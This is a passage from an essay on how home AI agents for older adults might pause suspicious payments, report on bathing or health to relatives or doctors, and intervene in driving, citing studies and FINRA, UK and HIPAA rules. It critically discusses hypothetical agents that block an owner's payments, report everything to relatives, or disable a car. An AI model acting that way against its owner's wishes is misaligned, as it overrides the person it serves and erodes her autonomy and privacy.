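Stopping payments meets the most resistance. Some of the Reddit posts that Wang and colleagues studied describe how the older person reacted to a warning. Relatives had locked accounts or changed logins in 33.3% of the posts where the person accepted the warning, but in only 8.9% of those where the person resisted or stayed involved with the scammer. Where the person resisted, relatives more often reported monitoring the phone or network, or taking over the finances. Resistance may not fully explain the difference, because the resisted cases could also be more serious. But people seem to agree to a lock mostly once they believe there is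 a scam, which is when they need it least. An agent that may have to pause payments should therefore get the owner's permission long before anything goes wrong.

### How many alerts would be false?

Suppose that 1,000 older people have an agent that looks for financial exploitation, and that someone is exploiting 10 of them. The agent catches 9 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which comes to 49.5 households. The share of its alerts that are right is

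9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = 0.154

or about 15%. The other 85% concern people who have bought a new boiler or treated a grandchild. These numbers are made up, but an agent that catches nine cases in ten and is wrong about only one innocent household in twenty sounds rather good, and a salesman could truthfully describe it that way. Its alerts are mostly false because there are 99 times as many innocent households as exploited ones.

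The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. In each row below, the agent still catches 90% of real cases:

| Exploited, per 1,000 | Innocent households flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 50 | 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 50 | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |

False alarms also accumulate over time. If the agent flags 5% of innocent households every month, and each month is independent of the others, 46% of them will have at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

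If every alert in the first example goes straight to a daughter or son, about 50 families get a false alarm so that 9 can learn of a real problem. Even when the alarm is false, the daughter learns what her mother bought, and a few such calls might persuade her that her mother can no longer manage money. If the alerts go to the owners instead, about 50 people have to answer a question they may find tiresome. This is a good reason to warn the owner first.

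People who are being deceived often say that they meant to make the payment, just as people who are not being deceived do. In 68% of the 3,979 Reddit posts that recorded a reaction, the older person resisted the warning or stayed involved. At that rate, about 6 of the 9 real victims would carry on after the agent warned them. This estimate is probably too high, because someone whose mother hung up on a scammer after one warning has little reason to write about it on Reddit. On the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, the older person still believed in the scheme in 41.9% of the posts where the family had confronted them, and those posts have the same bias.

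The type of scam also matters. Wang and colleagues found resistance more common in romance and investment scams than in phishing or the impersonation of officials. Persistent contact came up in 73% of the posts about romance scams, so by the time anyone objects, the victim may have been talking to the scammer for months. A message to the widow may be enough to stop her paying a fake gas bill, but it is much less likely to stop her sending money to a man she expects to marry.

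Asking "Did you mean to do this?" is therefore a poor test. The agent could ask whether she has ever met the person, or whether anyone told her to keep the payment secret. It could also point out that the account number differs from the one she usually pays. Scammers sometimes coach victims on what to say, although only 2% of the Reddit posts mention it. If these questions cleared nine out of ten false alarms but none of the 6 resistant victims, about 11 cases would remain. The agent could then alert a relative in each case. A little over half of those alerts would be right, and about 5 families would get a needless call instead of 50.

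Frequent warnings can also do harm. One grandfather in the Reddit posts ignored a police warning and cited his bank's alerts about small withdrawals as evidence that there was no scam. He apparently assumed the bank would have warned him about a real one. An agent that comments on every odd purchase could create the same false confidence, or teach its owner to ignore it.

### When the relative is the exploiter

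Alerting a relative only helps if that relative is acting in the older person's interest. Exploitation by a caregiver or relative was one of the six largest named categories in the Reddit posts Wang and colleagues studied. In 21% of the posts in that category, the exploiter had isolated the older person, compared with 6% of all posts. A nephew who has cut his aunt off from her friends could easily become her agent's only contact. He would then learn from an alert that the agent had noticed the exploitation, and perhaps how to avoid detection next time. Forum posts cannot establish how common this is, since exploiters have reason to stay silent and some victims don't know they are being exploited.

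A 73-year-old participant in Chang and colleagues' study described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to look for another lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an agent could raise the matter more safely than a person, because the children could not accuse it of wanting the money for itself. The idea is attractive but assumes that the son did not set up the agent.

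Shared logins make this kind of abuse hard to detect. When a daughter signs in as her mother, the bank records every payment as the mother's. An agent that reads the statement sees £80 spent at a supermarket but cannot tell whose food it was. Shared logins also cause false alarms when the help is honest, because a helper's shopping can look like a change in the owner's habits.

A proxy account would fix part of the problem. It gives the helper a separate login, so the older person keeps the password private and the bank can trace which payments the helper made. It can also limit what the helper sees. *Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* describes a prototype that its designers tested with 21 people. All of them were positive and many asked how to sign up, according to The Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults*. The test was small and the setting friendly, and no one had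 to use the account in daily life. But an agent could use the same arrangement, with its own login that shows the account for household bills and hides the savings. Anyone checking later could then separate the agent's payments from the widow's and the daughter's.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* (2017) requires a brokerage firm that holds back a payment to tell the trusted contact, unless it reasonably believes that the contact is doing the exploiting. If the firm later finds that the contact is innocent, it should tell them then, according to FINRA's answers to firms' questions. An agent could follow a cruder version of this rule and never alert the person who receives the money, but it would still miss a nephew who has the money paid to a friend. Naming two contacts who don't depend on each other would be safer, but many people may not have two. In the UK survey, 62% of helpers were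 the only person helping.

### What banks and brokers may do

Financial firms face the same choice between respecting an instruction and protecting the customer, and regulators have given them limited powers to delay.

FINRA's Rule 2165 allows, but does not require, a US brokerage firm to hold a suspicious payment or trade for up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 days if its own review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. It must explain the hold to the customer and the trusted contact within two business days. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles can impose a hold.

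Mutual funds may soon have a similar power. Almazora reports that the US Senate passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act unanimously on 18 November 2026, after the House approved it 414 to 2. The day after the Senate vote, industry groups were urging the president to sign it. Funds that opt in would have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and ask account holders to name a trusted contact.

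The British rule covers ordinary payments and people of any age. To delay a payment, a bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the business day after the order. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the delay is meant to give the bank time to question the customer or another relevant person, and must last no longer than necessary.

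| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Grounds | Longest pause, unless an authority extends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brokers | In force | People aged 65 and over, and adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their interests | Reasonable belief in financial exploitation | 55 business days (11 weeks) |
| US mutual funds | Passed by Congress | The same groups | Reasonable suspicion of exploitation | 25 business days (5 weeks) |
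| UK payments | In force since 30 October 2024 | Any payer | Reasonable grounds to suspect someone else's fraud or dishonesty | 72 hours beyond the usual deadline |

The limits differ so much partly because the money is for different things. Someone can usually wait a few weeks to withdraw an investment, but she cannot wait 11 weeks to pay for heating. Even a few weeks' delay to an investment withdrawal causes problems if she needs the money for a house or an operation. An agent that works with an everyday account should therefore copy the British limit.

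In August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let American firms extend holds to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, where the authorities need more time. Investigators are often slow, and in a 2020 survey, 53% of firms had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. The trade group ASA objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done everything right, InvestmentNews reports in *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. FINRA acknowledges that some investors may feel they lose more in autonomy than they gain in protection from a hold, and that it cannot estimate the size of such losses.

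The August filing also includes a "speed bump", a shorter delay that would apply to customers of any age when a firm reasonably believes that someone is defrauding them. In January FINRA proposed five business days rather than ten, partly out of concern for customers' autonomy, but the filing allows ten. The delay is meant to give the firm time to talk to the customer away from the scammer, explain the type of fraud and persuade her not to go ahead. This is soft paternalism, as in the example of the damaged bridge. A British bank has more power in one respect, because it uses the delay to decide whether to make the payment at all.

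None of these rules allows a firm to hold a payment merely because it is unwise. FINRA considered covering customers with failing capacity whom nobody was exploiting, but received too few comments to decide. So the agent that blocks the widow's gift to her nephew until she has dealt with the gas company would go further than these rules allow a broker or bank to go. It would need some reason to think that the nephew had deceived or pressured her. The British rule would cover such deception or pressure, since the dishonest person can be the one who receives the money, according to the note attached to *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024).

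### Safeguards an agent could copy

The time limit is the easiest safeguard to copy. A pause should end automatically after a day or two unless someone other than the agent extends it. Otherwise a forgotten alert could hold up a payment for weeks, and people with poor memory are the least likely to chase it up.

The agent should also tell the owner at once that it has paused a payment, and why. Which?'s *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected* notes that the draft British rules required banks to tell customers about a delay, the reasons for it and how customers could help resolve it. The consumer group supported delays provided banks did not impede legitimate payments. A useful message to the widow would name the payment, describe the suspected scam in a sentence and offer a way to reach a person.

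Review is harder to copy, because a brokerage firm has trained staff who decide on holds and must keep records of them, and the widow's agent has no compliance department. The obvious reviewer is her daughter, who may have an interest in the money. A bank employee would be more neutral. If the widow agreed in advance, the agent could report suspicious payments to the bank and let it decide whether to delay them. The agent might then not need the power to stop payments itself. The bank would also receive the false alarms, so the agent should still ask the widow about a payment before reporting it.

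A pause should also apply only to the suspicious payment. FINRA's guidance lets a firm restrict a whole account only if legitimate payments, such as regular bills, still go through. Letting bills through would spare the widow a second unpaid gas bill while someone looks into the gift. But regular payments can be exploitative too. One helper in the Devon Fields Consulting survey discovered that a neighbour had been paying for someone else's television licence and Amazon account. An agent that set up automatic payments and never reviewed them would have kept paying, so the agent should go through them with the owner once or twice a year.

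A British bank that delays a payment is liable to the customer for certain resulting costs, even if it later makes the payment, according to Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) and the draft regulations. This gives the bank a reason not to delay payments too readily. The maker of a home agent has the opposite incentive if a missed scam makes the news and a needless pause costs only the customer. A contract that made the company pay the late fees would partly correct this.

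## Telling relatives and doctors

In two of the storyboards that Chang and colleagues showed people, the agent shares information more personal than a bank balance. One agent tells a daughter that her parent has gone days without bathing, and the other tells a doctor about an older person's worrying behaviour. Neither message stops the older person from doing anything, so these acts look milder than blocking a payment. But unlike a blocked payment, which the bank can later release, the disclosure can't be undone once the daughter has heard it.

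### Reactions to the two storyboards

Chang and colleagues quote two people on the bathing scene, neither of whom discussed how the parent might feel. A healthy 79-year-old woman said the words "smart home" made her cringe, because "somebody else is gonna be smart enough to get in there". She was afraid of intruders, an objection that would apply to almost any connected device. A 20-year-old man who looks after his mother called the report "kind of a breach" but thought it was okay because the bot could help.

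He also seems to be the participant who worried that a bot might overhear something incriminating and "just tell the police". If so, he accepted a report about a parent's washing but not one about his own conversation. He is only one person, but the older adults in Schoenfeld and colleagues' discussions of home sensors similarly wanted to know how a spouse was doing and did not want their children to know too much about them.

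The published results include no comment on the bathing scene from anyone with memory problems. These participants may not have minded it, few of them may have seen it, or they may not have wanted to discuss washing in front of the relative who had come with them.

No one is quoted reacting to the scene in which the agent tells a doctor. The closest remark came from a 70-year-old woman with memory problems, who imagined a bot "providing the data" to her financial adviser, her attorney and health professionals. But she was describing a time when she was "not there mentally anymore" and others had to decide for her. Her remark is therefore little help in judging whether an agent should tell a doctor about odd behaviour by someone who still makes her own decisions.

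Other participants feared that an agent would reveal their secrets. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems said it could "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving. A rule against unprompted reports would not have reassured her, because her children would be asking for the information, whereas the agent in the bathing scene volunteers it.

Caregivers wanted to decide who else would find out about an older person's decline. One caregiver's father took it very hard when he could no longer manage his own money, and the son would not have wanted a bot to tell anyone but himself. Other caregivers also wanted the agent to hide the decline from friends and the rest of the family. They wanted to protect the older person's image, which is kind, but they assumed that they would be told themselves, when the older person might prefer to tell somebody else.

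Caregivers also feared both missing something important and getting too many alerts. A 64-year-old woman said alerts about her husband's driving would "just stress me", yet she did not want him to hurt himself or anyone else. An alert about dangerous driving at least gives her a reason to act that day, whereas a daughter who lives an hour away can do little about a missed bath before the weekend except feel guilty.

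### Help that adult children don't know about

Lee and colleagues studied how older people already control this kind of information. They interviewed each of their ten pairs three times, about a week apart, which let them ask whether the plans for the week had worked out and, if not, what had gone wrong. The first interview, at home, lasted about 90 minutes, and the other two took half an hour each. The older adults were between 64 and 86, had low incomes or lived in low-income areas, and reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing.

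One of them, an 86-year-old woman, uses a power wheelchair and has a catheter. Every morning her next-door neighbour comes over to help her put on her trousers, and a couple of other friends can step in. She leaves her front door unlocked for them. She works to keep her son from finding out about any of this. He has a full-time job and three children of about college age, and she tries not to call him more than she has to. He gets annoyed that she doesn't call more often and tells her he could have done things more easily himself.

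Many other participants hid signs of weakness from their adult children while telling neighbours or friends about the same needs. They gave each helper only the facts needed for the task. A neighbour who drove someone to an appointment usually learned the time and the address, but not the reason for the visit or who else was helping. One older adult left cheques, cash and a note of personal details on a table by the front door so that the people who ran her bank errands didn't need to enter the bedroom.

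This is stronger evidence than reactions to a storyboard, because it concerns what people do. But it has a large gap, because only one of the ten caregivers was an adult child. Five were friends or neighbours, three were spouses, and one was a grandson. The sons and daughters who supposedly hadn't been told mostly had no chance to comment, and some may have known more than they let on. One wife in the study knew more than she let on to her husband. While he showed the researchers his alarms and digital calendar, she silently mouthed "no", and she later explained that she quietly did the things he forgot.

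Lee and colleagues also did not ask the interviewees about agents, to avoid influencing how they described their current habits. So the interviews can't show that these people would refuse an agent that reports to their children, though the woman with the catheter probably wouldn't welcome one.

Some of the secrecy hid serious problems. Homes were so full of belongings that moving around was dangerous. Participants skipped meals and cancelled medical appointments, and many put off bathing because it took too much effort and they were afraid of falling. They made these compromises partly to avoid burdening their helpers and to keep looking independent, but a fall or an untreated illness could force them out of their homes. Their caregivers did not mention what wasn't getting done. Similarly, a 73-year-old woman in Chang and colleagues' study said she had limped for a long time without complaining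 and went to the doctor only when she "could hear the bones rubbing".

Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent could be an "early noticer" of such problems. At first, it might send a nearby friend just enough detail to help with one task, and later send a short summary to family further away. This seems a good idea, but nobody has yet tested it with the people concerned.

### What an agent that reports everything would destroy

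Suppose the 86-year-old woman had an agent that told her son everything it noticed. He would learn about the unlocked door, which is dangerous, and could have a key safe fitted in an afternoon. He might also hire someone to dress her in the mornings, and a loving son could reasonably do both.

However, she would lose a good deal. At present she chooses who sees her undressed, and she has not chosen her son. She also helps others. She sits with a friend's husband, who needs watching because of a health condition, and the friend goes to the bank for her. She also looks after a neighbour's young grand-nephew. If her son replaced the neighbours with a paid aide, she might be safer but would no longer be part of this exchange. Even if he changed nothing, she would know that he knew, and she could no longer be the independent mother she has tried to be for him.

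A full report would also reveal private information about the neighbours. If the agent logged who came in and why, the son would learn about the health of a man he may never have met. Neighbours who learned that an agent was recording their visits might come less often, which would weaken the arrangement that keeps her at home.

People would also stop telling the agent things. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025), a short review of research on AI assistants for older adults, describes people who saw assistants as a place to get help with drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, subjects they may be uncomfortable raising with relatives or doctors. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) reports on workshops with nine older adults and caregivers, in which older participants wondered whether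 asking an assistant about an affordable nursing home was riskier than searching online. If the question reached a daughter, she might start planning a move that her mother had only been curious about.

An older person who cannot turn off the reports may deceive the agent. Ho (2020), in *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?*, warns that people may abandon a monitoring system or try to trick it if it ignores their priorities. A woman whose agent tells her daughter when she bathes could easily trick it by running the shower for five minutes and staying dry. Her daughter would then have false evidence that all was well, and would be worse informed than if there were no monitor.

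Ho also worries about how much weight relatives and clinicians give a machine's findings. People tend to see algorithms as more objective than humans, so a family could use an agent's output to win an argument about what the older person should do. An 80-year-old woman in Chang and colleagues' study saw this objectivity as an advantage. She said the agent was "simply telling you stuff that happened", unlike a son who might be trying to take away her freedom. Her point holds only as long as the agent speaks to her alone, because a son who also hears from it can quote it in arguments with her.

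### Who people are willing to tell

*In-Home Monitoring and Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults* (Choi, 2019) reports interviews with 170 people, average age 77, at senior centres in South Korea. Only 23 of them (13.5%) did not want to share information from a home monitoring system with anyone. Participants were more willing to share with family and hospitals than with researchers, government agencies or insurance companies.

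People who lived with others were more willing to share information than people who lived alone. Their odds of sharing were 4.5 times as high for toilet use and 5.3 times as high for medication. If 40% of those living alone would share toilet information, for example, odds 4.5 times as high would mean that 75% of the others would. The ratio for vital signs was 20.5, but with only 170 participants this figure is probably very imprecise. People who live with family have fewer secrets to lose. The direction of the difference matters more than its size, because reporting agents are supposed to protect people who live alone, and they were less willing to share.

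Younger participants and those with better internet skills were also less willing to share. They may have better understood what could happen to the data, or been healthier and seen less need for monitoring. If internet skill is the reason, the next generation of 80-year-olds will be less willing to share than today's.

Choi's finding that people would share with family seems to conflict with what Lee and colleagues saw. Culture may explain part of the difference, and it may also be easier to agree to share data with "family" than to tell a particular son about a catheter. The published Korean results also include nothing about friends or neighbours, whom the Americans trusted with some of the most intimate tasks.

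Several years earlier, Luria, Zheng and colleagues at the same university studied secrets in younger families. For *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (2020), they showed storyboards about home agents to 18 families, with parents aged 37 to 58 and children aged 12 to 21. They interviewed each family together, so some of the children may have held back. Participants distinguished "insiders", who live in the home, from outsiders, and they would tell visiting relatives and friends more than they would tell neighbours. In Lee and colleagues' study, neighbours often knew more than the older people's children did. An older woman's agent that used the privacy settings of a family with teenagers could therefore tell her children things she would sooner tell a neighbour.

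The families of teenagers expected children to gain privacy as they grew up, but there is no such schedule for taking privacy away from a parent who has had it for 50 years. Still, some of what these families said probably applies to the widow's daughter. Parents felt that looking at all their children's information would be invasive, but admitted they would probably look if they could. One said she would be scared to know and also tempted. Luria and colleagues suggest that limiting parents' access may be better than giving them everything they want. If an app displays the time of her mother's last shower, a worried daughter will check it, even if she would never have asked.

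Almost everyone agreed the agent should alert parents in an emergency, but they disagreed about what counted as one. One parent wanted to hear only about threats to life, while another wanted to hear about "an orange flag". Families also could not decide what an agent should do when two members gave it conflicting instructions. One child thought a personal agent should be loyal to its owner but did not know what to expect from one shared by the whole family.

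### How a doctor differs from a relative

Unlike a daughter, who may tell her brother straight away, a doctor has a professional duty of confidentiality. A doctor can also look for a cause and treat it. Someone who stops washing may be depressed, in pain, afraid of falling or developing dementia, and each needs different help. The daughter has to guess the cause, although she may guess well because she remembers what her mother used to be like.

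Doctors could benefit from information that patients don't give them. Ho points out that continuous records show how a condition changes over time and may be especially useful for people who have trouble describing their symptoms. Someone who has forgotten a bad fortnight, for example, cannot mention it at an appointment. According to Chang and colleagues, early diagnosis and treatment of mild cognitive impairment can delay dementia or make it less likely, but most cases go undiagnosed. This is probably the best argument for letting an agent contact a doctor.

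However, much of what an agent notices would be of no use to a doctor. Ho uses the word "biomarkup" for signs that may point to a risk before anyone has reliable evidence that following them up improves health. Doing so costs money and can worry patients needlessly. The number of messages could also be a problem. If 500 patients of one practice had agents that each sent one message a month, the practice would have to read about 24 messages every working day.

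A message to a doctor can also have consequences that a message to a daughter does not. The doctor will probably put it in the patient's medical record, where other clinicians will read it for years. In some US states, including California and Pennsylvania, doctors must report certain conditions that impair driving, so a message about confusion could lead to the patient losing her licence. American long-term care insurers usually ask for an applicant's medical history and can turn her down because of it. If the agent mistook the widow's week at her sister's for a week of not washing, she could clear this up with her daughter in one phone call, but correcting her medical record might take months.

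So neither recipient is always the safer choice. A practical problem, such as a slippery bath, should go to someone who can fix it, and a new, unexplained change in behaviour should go to a doctor. In both cases the widow should normally agree first. Few people would object to an assistant sharing medical information with an emergency crew, since the crew needs it at once and has no further part in the patient's life. One caregiver in Singh and Martin-Hammond's workshops imagined an assistant that would tell firefighters about a patient's conditions and medicines as soon as they arrived.

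### Testing four rules on a missed bath

Suppose the widow has not used her shower for six days. Her agent detects this from the water meter and a motion sensor in the bathroom, but the readings don't show whether she has washed at the sink, as many people do when they find it hard to climb into a bath. In the storyboard, the agent would now tell her daughter. Four rules could restrain it, alone or together.

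One possible rule is that the agent must speak to the widow before it speaks to anyone else. It could mention that the shower has not run since Monday and ask whether something is wrong with it. If she has been washing at the sink, the agent doesn't need to tell anyone. If she is afraid of falling, it can suggest a grab rail and offer to ask her daughter to fit one. That request gives the daughter something useful to do without telling her that her mother hasn't washed for six days. This rule would prevent most of the harm in the bathing case. It works less well if the widow says she showered yesterday and believes it, because the agent then has to choose between her word and its sensors.

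The widow could also decide in advance who may learn what. She might want her neighbour to hear about washing, her daughter to hear about falls, and nobody to hear about her visitors. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for households with several agents. Each agent keeps its own memory, the agents get a person's consent in conversation before they share anything, and the family sets the threshold for a "duty to disclose". Its example is a teenager who confides in an agent that acts as a family therapist. A family can reasonably set the threshold for a teenager, but the widow is an adult and should set her own.

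Advance agreement also has problems. She may agree to more than she wants if her daughter is sitting next to her when the agent asks. She can't foresee every subject that will come up, and she may change her mind. Ho notes that people can gradually lose the capacity to withdraw consent to monitoring as their risk of unnoticed decline increases. An agent should therefore ask her again every few months, when she is alone, while she can still answer.

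An agent that could report only danger would not report six days without a shower, since that rarely harms anyone. It might do so if the widow had also stopped eating and was spending most of the day in bed. This rule would spare her daughter many alerts, but somebody has to define danger, and the families in Luria and colleagues' study could not agree on a definition. One parent suggested letting users mark on a list what they consider dangerous. The widow could do this, though she would probably mark fewer items than her daughter would. The rule would also prevent the agent from getting her help early, when a rail would do the most good.

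Finally, the agent could refuse to answer questions from relatives. Chang and colleagues considered scenes in which an agent would not tell family members how an older person in decline was behaving. Such a refusal would have protected the woman who thought a bot would "rat you out". But refusals can give information away. If the agent usually replies that the widow is fine and one day declines to answer, her daughter will assume something is wrong. So it has to give the same reply, such as "Please ask her yourself", whether or not there is anything to hide. It also must not lie, because a daughter who catches it in one lie can't believe its next reassurance, even about something as serious as a fall.

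A complete refusal would be hard on a daughter whose mother has not picked up the phone all day. The widow could agree to one exception, letting the agent confirm that she has been up and about since morning. That would tell her daughter what she most needs to know without mentioning the shower.

In the bathing case, the agent should first talk to the widow, then ask her permission to request specific help from someone she has chosen for that subject. It should contact others without her permission only for dangers she listed beforehand. What it should do if she can no longer understand the problem is a separate question.

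### Rules for clinicians and chatbots

The US federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, resemble this combination. They allow a clinician to talk to a relative involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees, has the chance to object and does not, or if the clinician can infer from the circumstances that the patient does not object. The clinician should share only what is relevant to the relative's part in that care. If the patient is absent or unable to decide, the clinician may share information when this is in the patient's best interests. Clinicians may also warn someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. These are permissions, so a clinician can usually stay silent.

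Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, advises them to ask patients what they want shared, with whom and in what circumstances. It considers this particularly important for patients who may lose capacity. If a patient who is able to decide refuses to let a doctor tell her daughter something, the doctor may encourage her to reconsider but must usually respect her answer. The daughter can still tell the doctor what she has seen, and the doctor should listen but should not promise to keep the conversation from the patient. An agent that contacts a doctor should also expect that the patient may be told, so it should always tell her itself first.

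HIPAA covers health care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover an agent that a family buys for itself, even if the agent holds more information about the older person's health than their doctor does. The limits on such an agent come mostly from the policies of the company that provides it and from consumer and data protection law.

The company that makes the underlying model also has rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its stated aims include meeting the needs of users and developers, preventing serious harm to users or others, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. These aims may conflict when the widow misses a bath. She may be the user, but the developer may have built the product for daughters, and a company that fears lawsuits has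 a reason to report too much. The aims are too broad to settle whether her daughter is told, so that choice falls largely to whoever designs the product.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) announced a feature that lets any adult user nominate one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, to receive safety alerts. That person has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly, and suggests how to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no details or transcripts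 of the chat.

| | Bathing storyboard | US clinician | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient | Not specified | The patient, if she is able to | The user |
| What allows a disclosure | Days without bathing | The relative's part in her care, or a serious and imminent threat | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Does the person hear first? | Not specified | Usually | Yes |
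| What the recipient learns | That the parent has not bathed | What is relevant to the recipient's role | The general reason |
| Who checks the facts | Nobody mentioned | The clinician | Trained reviewers |

The design follows three of the four rules. It may also follow the fourth in practice, because OpenAI describes no way for the contact to ask for more. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves, which matters for caregivers who already feel overwhelmed. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not help with the widow's shower.

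Extending it to everyday care would require some changes. A single contact is not enough for someone who wants her neighbour to know one thing and her son another. Human review would also be harder to justify. Most people would probably accept a stranger reading part of a conversation when a life may be at stake. But to review a missed bath, the stranger would have to see records of when the widow uses her bathroom, and she might find that more humiliating than a message to her daughter. Asking the widow would be a better check, because she knows whether she washed at the sink.

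## Stopping someone from driving

An agent has a better reason to speak up about driving than about most things it notices at home, such as six days without a shower, because a driver who misses a stop sign can kill someone else.

In one of the storyboards by Chang and colleagues, Pat, a driver with memory impairment, lives alone and has turned down her son's offer to drive her to the doctor. When she tells him that she stopped at a green light only once, the agent adds that last week she also veered onto the shoulder and almost missed a stop sign.

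In this scene, the agent only corrects Pat in front of her son. A more forceful agent could recommend that she stop driving, or disable the car. Each act needs its own justification, since being right about last week's incidents does not give an agent the authority to decide whether she drives.

### Who would notice, and who would say so

Most of the healthy participants believed they would notice when their driving became unsafe, and that their families would easily step in. The 73-year-old woman who had limped until she could hear the bones in her knee rubbing called herself "pretty observant". She expected her husband or children to say something, but thought she could decide on her own.

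The 73-year-old relies on her husband to speak up, but her own family gives her little reason to expect that he will. Her 92-year-old mother-in-law knocked off about four side mirrors and kept driving, and apparently none of the older woman's children, presumably including the husband, objected. A mechanic finally stopped her by telling her he could no longer inspect her car.

The 73-year-old thought her mother-in-law might have listened to an agent because it is "like a stranger", which would have let the older woman give in without embarrassment. But the mechanic went beyond neutral advice by refusing her something she needed to keep the car on the road. The story is therefore better evidence for involving an outsider who can refuse something than one who can only give an opinion. Many participants also imagined an agent that had lived with Pat for years, which would not be much of a stranger.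 In a companion study of whom an agent should work for, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) leave the agent's role as a mediator in arguments about driving to future research.

People with memory problems worried more about being exposed, like the woman who thought a bot would "rat you out" to her children. The caregiver who dreaded alerts about her husband's driving but also feared an accident called her situation "a catch-22". Her husband was the only person in the study diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, so she had more direct experience of the problem than most. She might find one suggestion she could act on, such as a driving assessment, easier to live with than a message after every mistake.

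Chang and colleagues quote nobody on the interruption itself and report no reaction to an agent that disables a car. Reig, a co-author, lists making a car "not function" among the restrictions that the wider research project covers, so the idea is serious. Many participants relied on public transport and some had never driven, so they may have been less attached to cars than most Americans their age.

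### How well drivers judge themselves

Research on self-assessment suggests the confident participants have some reason to worry. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder*, a literature review, cites findings that about 20% of people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease misjudged their own driving, though most did not. But people with Alzheimer's and their spouses rated the patients' driving higher than independent evaluators did. Adult children's ratings matched actual driving better than spouses' ratings, so Pat's son's opinion deserves more weight than a husband's would. Doctors can also be too generous. In one comparison, a neurologist gave patients an average score of 8.0, while a driving instructor gave them 5.1.

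People without dementia can also misjudge how well they drive. *Self-Perception and the Relation to Actual Driving Abilities* found that, among people who had lost part of their field of vision, self-ratings were unrelated to performance in a simulator. In *Self-awareness predicts fitness to drive among adults referred to occupational therapy evaluation*, people with a more accurate view of their driving were more likely to be fit to drive. The result only just reached statistical significance, but it makes sense, because someone who knows she struggles to drive in the dark can avoid driving at night.

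None of this shows that the 73-year-old is wrong about her driving today, but her prediction is weaker. Dementia can leave people unaware of their own decline, which clinicians call anosognosia, and then they can't adjust their driving to suit it. In ten years she may be a poor judge of her driving without having noticed the change.

### Harm to other people

If the widow loses her savings to a scammer, most of the harm falls on her, so her refusal of help counts for a great deal. Pat's driving could also hurt a cyclist, and she cannot accept that risk on the cyclist's behalf. Stopping her to protect the cyclist is not paternalism, because it is not done for her own good.

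Her decision-making capacity also matters less here. People take a drunk man's keys without checking whether he understands the risks. A driver who fully understands her own decline still has no right to impose the danger on others. *Cognitive impairment and driving* notes that the law in different countries treats driving as a privilege that the state grants through a licence. Choices such as skipping a bath or giving money to a nephew don't require a licence.

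This argument justifies only what makes other people safer. It might allow the agent to report the stop sign, but not where Pat was going or whom she visited. It also needs a threshold, because every driver endangers others to some extent. A fair threshold would be the same for drivers of any age.

### What people lose with the car

Former drivers are more often depressed than current ones. *Driving Cessation Is Associated with Poorer Mental Health* (Stinchcombe, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,415 former drivers with 44,694 current drivers in a large Canadian study of ageing. The former drivers had at least twice the odds of depression, after adjustment for age, sex, physical health, social support and community participation. Adjusting for support and participation may understate the harm, since stopping driving could itself reduce both.

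*Driving Cessation and Social Participation in Late Life* (Qin, 2020) reviewed seven American studies, six of which linked giving up driving to changes in at least one part of social life, such as volunteering or contact with other people. A lift from a relative may not make up for this. *Select physical performance measures and driving outcomes in older adults* cites research in which people who cut down or stopped driving were at greater risk of worsening depressive symptoms even if they had a spouse who could drive them. It also mentions a possible link with moving into long-term care, which Pat's family presumably wants to avoid.

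Some of these people were unwell before they stopped driving. In *Health Status and Driving Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, people with diagnosed depression were 3.64 times as likely to give up driving as others. So the raw comparisons probably exaggerate how much harm stopping does, though it very likely does some. The harm also depends on money and on where someone lives. One 80-year-old in Chang and colleagues' study said that "Uber is for the rich", and *Longitudinal Research on Aging Drivers (LongROAD)* points to the difficulties outside cities, where there are few other ways to get around.

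### Can an agent identify an unsafe driver?

An agent in the car has a clear advantage over a doctor or an examiner because it monitors every trip. *AIoT-based Continuous, Contextualized, and Explainable Driving Assessment for Older Adults* (2026) argues that occasional clinic visits and licence checks miss decline because it comes on slowly and experience can mask it. The paper links uneven speed to reduced attention, hesitation at turns to trouble with planning and decisions, and drifting out of lane to problems judging space.

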